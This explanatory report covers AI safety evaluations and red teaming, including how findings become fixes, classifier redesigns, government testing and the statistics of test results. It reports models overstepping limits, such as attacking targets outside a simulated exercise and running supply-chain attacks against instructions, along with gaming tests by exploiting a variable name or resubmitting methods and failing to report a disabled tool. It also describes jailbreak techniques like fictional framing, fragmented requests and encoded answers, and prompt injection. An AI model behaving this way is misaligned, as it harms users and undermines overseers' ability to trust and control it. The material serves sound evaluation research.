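# Safety evaluations and red teaming of AI systems: their effect on deployed models, and how they are funded

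## What are safety evaluations and red teaming, and how could they make an AI system safer?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, run to judge the system's risks. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now browse the web, write and execute code, and send messages on a user's behalf. Red teaming is the part of this work in which people or other models deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a new model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to treat the results as their main evidence. Tests only produce information, so a system becomes safer when someone acts on the results.

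### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. In a simple one, testers describe a virus experiment that went wrong and ask the model to find the mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model, includes 322 questions of this type. Astra got 55.8% of them fully right, compared with the 31% that OpenAI treats as the score of a strong human expert. A high score means that the model could help someone who wants to cause harm, not that the model itself behaves badly.

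An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act as its developer intends, without deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. In one such test, OpenAI gives a model a question that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and checks whether the final answer mentions that no search took place. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the disabled tool about ten times as often as its successor, Astra.

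Safeguard tests check the measures a developer adds to limit harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access. A tester might tell a chatbot that he is fourteen, ask where to buy vodka, and see whether the age protections take effect.

Red teaming differs from safety evaluations more in method than in aim. Testers start with a goal and improvise ways to reach it. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a tester might ask again for a scene in a thriller, then in an obscure language, then one harmless-looking step at a time. An input that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, agreed that red teaming has no established best methods. People also use the term loosely, often interchangeably with elicitation, the effort to draw out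 the best performance a model is capable of. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the American cybersecurity agency CISA in treating red teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing and validation.

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the side that stood for the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security adopted the term for exercises in which specialists think and act like an attacker. These exercises usually have a definite target, such as getting into a network, so the team can tell whether it succeeded, whereas it is much less clear what counts as "breaking" a chatbot.

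### The bare model and the finished product

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model, which is the trained algorithm, from the system, which adds the interface, the data, the hardware and everything else around it. ChatGPT is a system. Filters scan its inputs and outputs, tools connect the model to other services, and OpenAI can close a user's account.

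One good reason for testers to remove a model's safeguards is that refusals hide its abilities. Astra scored 63.3% on sixty multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, but it refused so many that OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. For some capability tests, the company uses a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. It also runs many of its behaviour tests with the outer safeguards off to check the model itself.

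Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the risks of the finished product. The product may be safer because of instructions added to the model. OpenAI put its models into simulated offices, with email, browsers and sales software, and counted how often they did something harmful that the user had not wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when the testers added a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. For Astra it fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so nearly all of Astra's advantage came from the model itself. But a product can also fail in its connections to other software. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, where red teaming the language model alone will not reveal failures in the exchange.

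### One model from training to release

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, which testers can start evaluating before training ends. This early testing sometimes reveals flaws in the test itself. In an evaluation of protein binding, OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had used a variable name containing "single_true" to infer how many correct answers each question had. OpenAI is retiring that evaluation.

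During a cyber evaluation, agents based on OpenAI models other than Astra compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held certain larger runs for longer while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training environment.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which staff use the new model as a coding agent, often with real credentials and real company code, before any customer has access. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model has to pass before staff may use it, followed by a period of restricted use before wider access inside the company. OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks that employees had previously given to coding agents, had Astra produce the next turn of each, and used software to simulate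 the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 of Sol's, for conduct to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting stored data without asking.

Meanwhile, developers keep testing the model's capabilities, because the results determine how much protection it needs. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to produce one for the official version. Based on findings like these, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the level of cyber ability for which the company's own rules require the strictest safeguards.

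Safeguard tests and jailbreak red teaming mostly happen near the end, since the safeguards have to exist first. Outside testers usually start late too, although a few evaluators now work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, with automatic monitoring of every session in which it uses tools.

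The timing of a test is always a compromise. The table below follows Ahmad and colleagues' account of red teaming at each stage.

| Version under test | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | Raw abilities, in time to influence later training | Abilities that later training brings out; the safety of the product |
| Later version with refusal training | Whether refusals hold | Filters and other protections outside the model |
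| Near-final version with filters | Whether the main protections hold | Enforcement in live use, such as detecting and responding to abuse |
| Released product | How the protections perform as users meet them | The chance to act before anyone has access |

### How a test could lead to a safer system

Drawing an analogy with cybersecurity, CSET points out that red teaming measures security but does not by itself improve it. A company that promises to red-team a model "for safety" is promising to measure its safety, though many listeners take this as an assurance that the model will be safe. Any improvement must come from a further step. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing a model, fixing it and testing it again before the developer decides whether to release it.

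The most direct way testing can make an AI system safer is by finding flaws that the developer then fixes. When outside testers attacked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, they found that "visual synonyms", roughly descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual images. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI reinforced those defences before it deployed the system. This only works if testers find flaws that real users would also find, but Feffer and colleagues note that some testers on a fixed time slot kept returning to whichever topic yielded harmful output most easily. The fix also has to cover all inputs of the same kind, not just the examples in the report. To check this, OpenAI takes half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that it kept out of training. Later models need to keep the fix too, so the company tries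 old jailbreaks again on new models.

Sometimes a test reveals an ability, such as skill at finding software bugs, that a developer cannot remove without making the model worse at legitimate work. The developer can instead hold the model back or give it to fewer people. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Such measures depend on getting the result before launch, on elicitation good enough to reveal the model's real ability, and on someone with authority who is willing to wait. Feffer and colleagues examined six earlier red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release. They suggest this is because an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend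 blocking a launch, while an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to block the launch.

Developers can also use tests to decide which safeguards to build. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges modelled on parts of its own internal systems, to learn where extra hardening would be worthwhile. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (the software that executes other programs), but only five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies. A security team can use these results to set priorities. The safeguard it chooses must then match the threat, be tested itself, and be tolerable to the people it affects. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work by people who defend networks, and every false alarm gives people a reason to loosen the safeguards.

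Publishing results is the least direct way for evaluations to make a system safer. Customers, journalists, regulators and rival companies could read a bad result and hold the developer to account. The system card does contain unflattering results. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500. A business that runs such agents can use that finding right away. For publication to work more generally, the developer has to include results that make it look bad, readers need enough detail to judge them, and some of those readers need to be able to put pressure on the developer. The detail is often missing. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an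 industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

### The missing comparison

Ideally, one would measure how much testing helps by releasing the same model twice, once with testing and once without, and counting the harms, but nobody does this. Comparing a new model with an old one is a poor substitute. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests and Sol 59%, but the two models differ in training data, training methods and general ability, so the figures don't show how much of this large gain came from testing. OpenAI's system card also notes that the fixed jailbreak prompts came from attackers told to beat earlier models, so earlier models were bound to do badly on them.

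The public also gets its information through the developer. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and the companies said so little about their fixes that it was often hard to tell whether they had dealt with the risks. OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards report for Astra but keeps the full version internal, partly because the details could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but outsiders still cannot check the summary against the full report.

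Prevented harms are also hard to measure, because a would-be attacker who gives up after the third refusal leaves nothing to count. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It may be right, but the evidence is its own reconstruction. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Without that baseline, nobody knows the uplift, which is the extra harm the model makes possible, or how much of it a safeguard removed.

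Some evidence does exist, but its quality varies widely. Before-and-after tests of a fix deserve the most weight, because they keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the fix. The trial of the confirmation policy comes close to this design. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions dropped from 38.0% to 7.4% with the policy in place, a fall that is hard to explain any other way. CSET recommends a similar comparison for red teaming, in which the model is tested with and without its safeguards. Such tests still cover only the tasks they include, and they don't show whether the developer would have made the same fix without a red team.

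Experiments on auditing in other industries rank second. A regulator can inspect some firms at random and leave others alone, which provides the untested comparison group that AI lacks. But a finding about factories may not apply to a handful of AI companies whose product changes every few months. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* draws a parallel with medicine, where early regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as proof of safety, and failures such as thalidomide led to demands for larger trials with methods fixed in advance.

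Case histories like Astra's come third. They can trace a finding to a decision, which a refusal rate can't, but the company usually writes them and chooses which ones to share.

Comparisons between developers are, for now, the weakest of the four, even though they resemble a natural experiment. Companies differ in much besides their testing, and their numbers rarely measure the same thing. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems against attack, estimated that hidden instructions in web pages, files and other outside content could hijack Astra in 8.5% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. Another developer that allowed the attacker only one attempt could report a lower rate for a model that was no safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the conditions under which an attack success rate counts as a measurement of safety.

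## What is the evidence that testing has made deployed models safer?

The best evidence comes from safeguards against misuse. Several AI companies have let testers attack their filters, fixed the weaknesses the testers found, and let them attack again. Getting some leading models to help with a biological or chemical weapon now takes far more effort than it did in 2024. There is less evidence that testing has improved how the models themselves behave, and there is some evidence against it. Nearly all of the evidence consists of attack counts and test scores.

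### How a finding becomes a fix

When a tester gets a chatbot to describe a step in making a nerve agent, the developer first has to decide whether the attack worked, since a long, confident answer may be wrong or no more useful than a textbook. A large red-teaming programme produces hundreds of thousands of messages, too many for experts to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore uses another language model to check each answer against a list of the details that a full answer would contain.

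The developer then turns the successful attack into training data. A single example is of little use because an attacker can reword it, so the developer produces many variants by paraphrasing it, translating it and applying the same trick to other questions. It can use these to retrain the model to refuse, or to train a classifier, a separate filter that scans the conversation and blocks harmful content. The training data must also include harmless requests that look similar, or the system will learn to refuse those too, such as ordinary chemistry questions. Testers then attack the repaired system again, preferably with attacks that were not used in training.

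Researchers have gradually automated this loop. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions meant to provoke another into offensive answers, and used a classifier to detect the failures. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to attack models by hand, and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. In 2023, researchers at Meta published multi-round automated red teaming (MART), which combined automated attacks with training to fix the failures they exposed. In each round, the attacker model was trained on the prompts that had worked, and the target model was trained on safe answers to those prompts.

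### Anthropic's classifiers before and after

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented product of this cycle. The original design has two filters, one that checks what the user types and one that checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filters should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. To create training data for the filters, a language model without the usual refusals writes examples of both, and software disguises them with known jailbreak techniques.

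Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

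However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. The attackers did find one useful fault. One of them seemed to have succeeded completely, but the filter had flagged the answer, and a bug in the software around the filter had then let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words).

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which Sharma and colleagues tested with software instead of people. They sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques kept out of the filters' training. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its refusal training, and less than 5% of the time with the filters on. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions, and running the system took 23.7% more computing.

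The comparison shows that the filters work on those attacks. It is weaker evidence of how much red teaming contributed, because part of the gain comes from having any filter. No human attackers had yet attacked the practical version.

Attackers did get through this generation of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk flaws. Each was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions. The attacks exploited two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them, or they could get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a filter that saw only the answer.

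In response to this finding, Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that checks the answer together with the question. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found flaws, but took 50% more computation than the old pair. Anthropic then added a lighter filter in front, so that the full filter checks only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the lighter filter is a "linear probe", a simple calculation on signals that the model already produces, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full filter.

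| Version of the filters | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter followed by a full one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
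| Final version with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The flaw counts are small. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four flaws, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. The filters also guarded different Claude models from round to round, and Anthropic changed the target questions and the prize money. Even so, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions.

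The figures for computing use and refusals are more reliable than the flaw counts, and they may matter more. The final version of the filter uses less than a twentieth of the computing power of the earlier pair and refuses one in 2,000 ordinary requests, so a company under commercial pressure can leave such a filter switched on.

All these numbers come from Anthropic's own staff and depend on who was attacking. No single jailbreak from the bounty hunters had worked on every question, but expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

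### How long an expert needs to break in

UK AISI, which attacks the systems of several developers, has seen the same progress from outside. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer forbidden questions about biological weapons, using a weakness that was already public. Against another system, released six months later, they had to invent a new attack and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

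This comparison also has only two data points. AISI doesn't name the systems, and they may come from different companies, so the comparison isn't a before-and-after test of one product. AISI attributes the improvement to the extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to a greater effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

There is a decent argument that this credit is deserved. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). So safeguards don't seem to improve automatically as models become more intelligent. Resistance seems to depend instead on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. But this comparison doesn't separate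 the effect of testing from the effect of building.

Seven hours is not long for a determined attacker, though AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and its testers often have inside information that a criminal lacks. Later results have been less encouraging. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried from OpenAI's list. The seven-hour result concerned biology rather than hacking, so the shorter time doesn't show that defences had weakened. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so there is only OpenAI's word, and no independent evidence, that the repair succeeded.

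Counting expert hours also understates the effort when machines do much of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team wearing down a system's refusals with thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours an attacker needs could fall again even if no safeguard gets weaker.

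### The flaws that governments reported in 2025

ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, is the best candidate for a case where testing clearly improved a product that people were already using. In July 2025 CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the AI itself, and this worked about half the time.

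An attacker could have used the flaws to take remote control of the computer the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on other websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's own staff might have found them in time, but the flaws looked harmless to specialists on first inspection, and recognizing the danger took both conventional hacking skills and knowledge of AI systems.

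Over the same months, UK AISI was working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its team attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the team attacked again. The two groups met about once a week from May until after the release of GPT-5 in August, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the repairs involved training of the kind described above, such as improving a monitor against the jailbreaks that had beaten it. OpenAI also made more mundane repairs, changing the settings in some product configurations that had let harmful content in or out unfiltered.

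UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end, OpenAI reports. Developing a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques, and it set off so many alarms along the way that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker's account first. (The testers had the banning system switched off.)

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both institutes, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes narrow and broad fixes. Testers found that certain false annotations could get a request past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the vulnerability. They also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding the filters couldn't detect. Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped that jailbreak but not similar ones. Findings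 about disguised and fragmented requests led to further changes, and Cunningham and colleagues give similar weaknesses as the reason for their new filter.

The companies wrote these accounts, and neither published success rates from before and after the repairs. The institutes back up the accounts in outline. AISI reports "dozens of vulnerabilities" from its work with the two firms on biological safeguards, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, refers to concrete security improvements. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. So there is little reason to doubt that the flaws were real and that the companies acted on them, but a list of repairs doesn't show how many similar flaws remained.

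### Training away bad behaviour

Filters help against people who misuse a model, but they do much less about a model that flatters its user, invents facts or exceeds its instructions. The developer has to change the model itself to fix those problems, and it is difficult to tell whether the change is real, because a model that improves on an honesty test may have become more honest or may have learnt to recognise the test.

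In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to deal with this problem while using AI agents to do the repair work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and leaking private information. For each failure, they set five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and tested it on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to two days.

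The scoring made it hard to score well by overfitting. It used the geometric mean of the gains, which multiplies them together, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents improved the scores on all ten failures.

To test whether the improvements generalised, the researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The researchers also ran Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the repaired models did better on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents could see only one benchmark, the resulting fix did not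 generalise.

The improvements were often partial. In the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to study their own set-up, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to game the process in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Those small models were not products with millions of users, so to get closer to practice, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the checkpoint to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising for the Petri audit itself,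 so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on the small models. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would last through a long period of further training on other tasks, which real models often undergo.

The method also depends on having a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this danger by choosing failures that already have benchmarks, and they accept that their agents would have no benchmark to work with for new or rare failures.

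GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's office and coding tests, but it overstepped more often in a simulated hacking exercise. UK AISI gave the exercise to three OpenAI models and counted how often each went beyond it to complete a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never did, Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

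Testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so customers would not have seen this behaviour in the same form. Part of the rise is probably due to greater skill, since a weaker model may try the same thing and fail. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as consent. It may have detected that the exercise was a simulation. Still, this behaviour became more common across three successive models that went through safety testing, so the improvements on OpenAI's own tests evidently did not carry over to it.

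### Do developers that test more have safer products?

If testing works, the companies that take it most seriously should have the safest products. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison that seems to support this. It tested 1,500 combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. The requests covered hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one subject.

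*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the search found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for the other two. The estimate for Grok's weakest subject was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

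Testing conditions were identical, which makes this comparison much better than one based on the companies' own reports. It shows that defences against these attacks exist and that two large companies had not put adequate ones in place. It can't show that testing made the difference, because Anthropic and OpenAI also spend heavily on filters, monitoring and safety staff, and a company that cares about misuse will do all of these things alongside testing. Google also tests its models, and Gemini still did badly. AISI attributes such gaps partly to companies' choices about which products get their most advanced safeguards.

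The comparison also depends on the choice of attacks. Developers can train against published techniques, and Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's system, so Anthropic may have had some practice defending against FAR.AI. That would be a success for testing in one sense, but it would make the comparison a poor guide to how well Claude resists an attacker with new ideas.

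FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. But according to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card says UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reportedly reproduced those attacks and dealt with them. If Penligent's summary is right, a model can get a perfect result against known techniques and still be regularly defeated by skilled people. FAR.AI itself presents its standard as a minimum.

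The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes a broader ranking called the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices. Companies earn a higher grade partly by assessing risks and publishing the results, so the grade can't also serve as independent proof that doing so makes products safer.

Public scandals are more direct evidence of how deployed models behave, but they are a haphazard sample. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and xAI apologised. xAI traced the episode to a change in the software around the model, which even thorough testing of the model beforehand would not have caught. Grok also replies to people in public, where journalists can see it, while most chatbots fail in private conversations. The number of scandals therefore depends on visibility, popularity and how permissive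 a company wants its product to be, as well as on testing.

### What the fixes have not achieved

Fixing the flaws that testing finds has not yet produced a system that experts can't break. By the time of its trends report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, including those with the strongest defences. But finding a jailbreak now takes more time and resources, which will deter some attackers and give the company more chances to notice the rest.

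That progress is also concentrated in a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads UK AISI's red team, gives typical jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies points out that the same model can look very robust in its system card and then embarrass its maker on social media, because the card concentrated on the well-defended subject. Even within a dangerous subject, models answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

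Models can improve in neglected areas when someone tests them. FAR.AI found that many leading models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, including incitement and radicalisation, without any special attack. It reported this to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their later models made such attempts far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The companies changed much else between those models, so the whole improvement can't be credited to FAR.AI. But the size of the drop suggests that the earlier weakness was due more to a lack of attention than to any technical obstacle.

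Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, has been harder to prevent. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal testers found a new class of these attacks on its Atlas browser in 2025, and that the company released a security update. Testing led to a fix in this case, but OpenAI warned at the same time that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers with ten attempts. Developers can't simply block material from strangers, because agents have to read it to be useful.

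This approach largely doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and leave the filters off. If a tester finds a flaw after release, the developer can't fix the copies people already have. Davies estimates that these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Evidence that a model is harder to break is also not enough to show that it is safe. AISI measures how long it takes to make a model comply with forbidden requests, but not whether a novice could use the answers, which the attack may have made useless. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of difficult science questions using two methods of the sort that had beaten the old filters, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A successful jailbreak can therefore be less dangerous than it looks. But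 the losses varied considerably, and an attacker can keep looking for a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Finally, a refusal protects the public only if the person refused can't get the same help elsewhere. Someone whom Claude turns away can try Grok, at a cost FAR.AI put at $58. AISI still sees value in strong defences on the most capable models, because they delay dangerous abilities becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, such as by repairing vulnerable software before the tools to attack it spread. How long the delay lasts depends on the developers with the weakest safeguards, and AISI put the best open models only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

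## How much can a good test result prove?

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, as CSET notes. If one tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the chatbot can do it, however often it refuses later. But if ten thousand attempts fail, the next one may still succeed. A clean result is still some evidence of safety, and for simple tests it is possible to calculate how much.

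### What 10,000 clean trials leave open

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. A model with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three.

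If a product is used 1.2 billion times a week, a bound of 3 failures per 10,000 uses still allows up to 360,000 failures a week. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but the test can't rule out the larger one. To lower the bound to 1,200 failures a week, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

Attackers can keep trying, so an attack that rarely works is still likely to succeed eventually. If an attack works once in 1,000 independent tries on average, the chance that it works at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 3,000 tries it is 95%. A tester who stopped after 100 tries would have a 90% chance of never seeing the attack work.

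### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that they are a random sample of real use, and that the judge catches every failure, but each of these assumptions is usually false.

Test writers often produce prompts in families by rewording a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 25 versions provide less information than 25 unrelated prompts. To correct for this approximately, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 unrelated ones, and the bound on weekly failures rises from 360,000 to about 1.2 million.

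Published results often leave out information a reader would need to correct them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a bad answer. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers can't calculate how often a user sending one of these prompts would get a bad answer.

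Test prompts also differ from what people type. If a test leaves out a kind of request that attackers use, a result with no failures gives no upper limit on how often that kind of request works.

The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful is usually another piece of software. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) checked eight automated judges against a human's labels. The widely used HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers the human had labelled harmful. If a judge misses failures at that rate, the earlier figure of 360,000 becomes 640,000.

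### Which claims a clean result supports

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude from problems like these that safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are close to worthless. According to Kaur, a benchmark can establish some claims but not others, and a developer can calculate which before running it.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at a certain rate, and that it fails half as often. A test run with no failures makes the higher rate less likely, but how much less depends on the rate. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, a run with no failures on AdvBench cuts the odds of that rate, relative to the lower one, by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. At 1 in 100,000, the run is almost uninformative, because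 a model with either failure rate would nearly always pass.

The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a model with a given failure rate would pass without a single failure, assuming independent trials.

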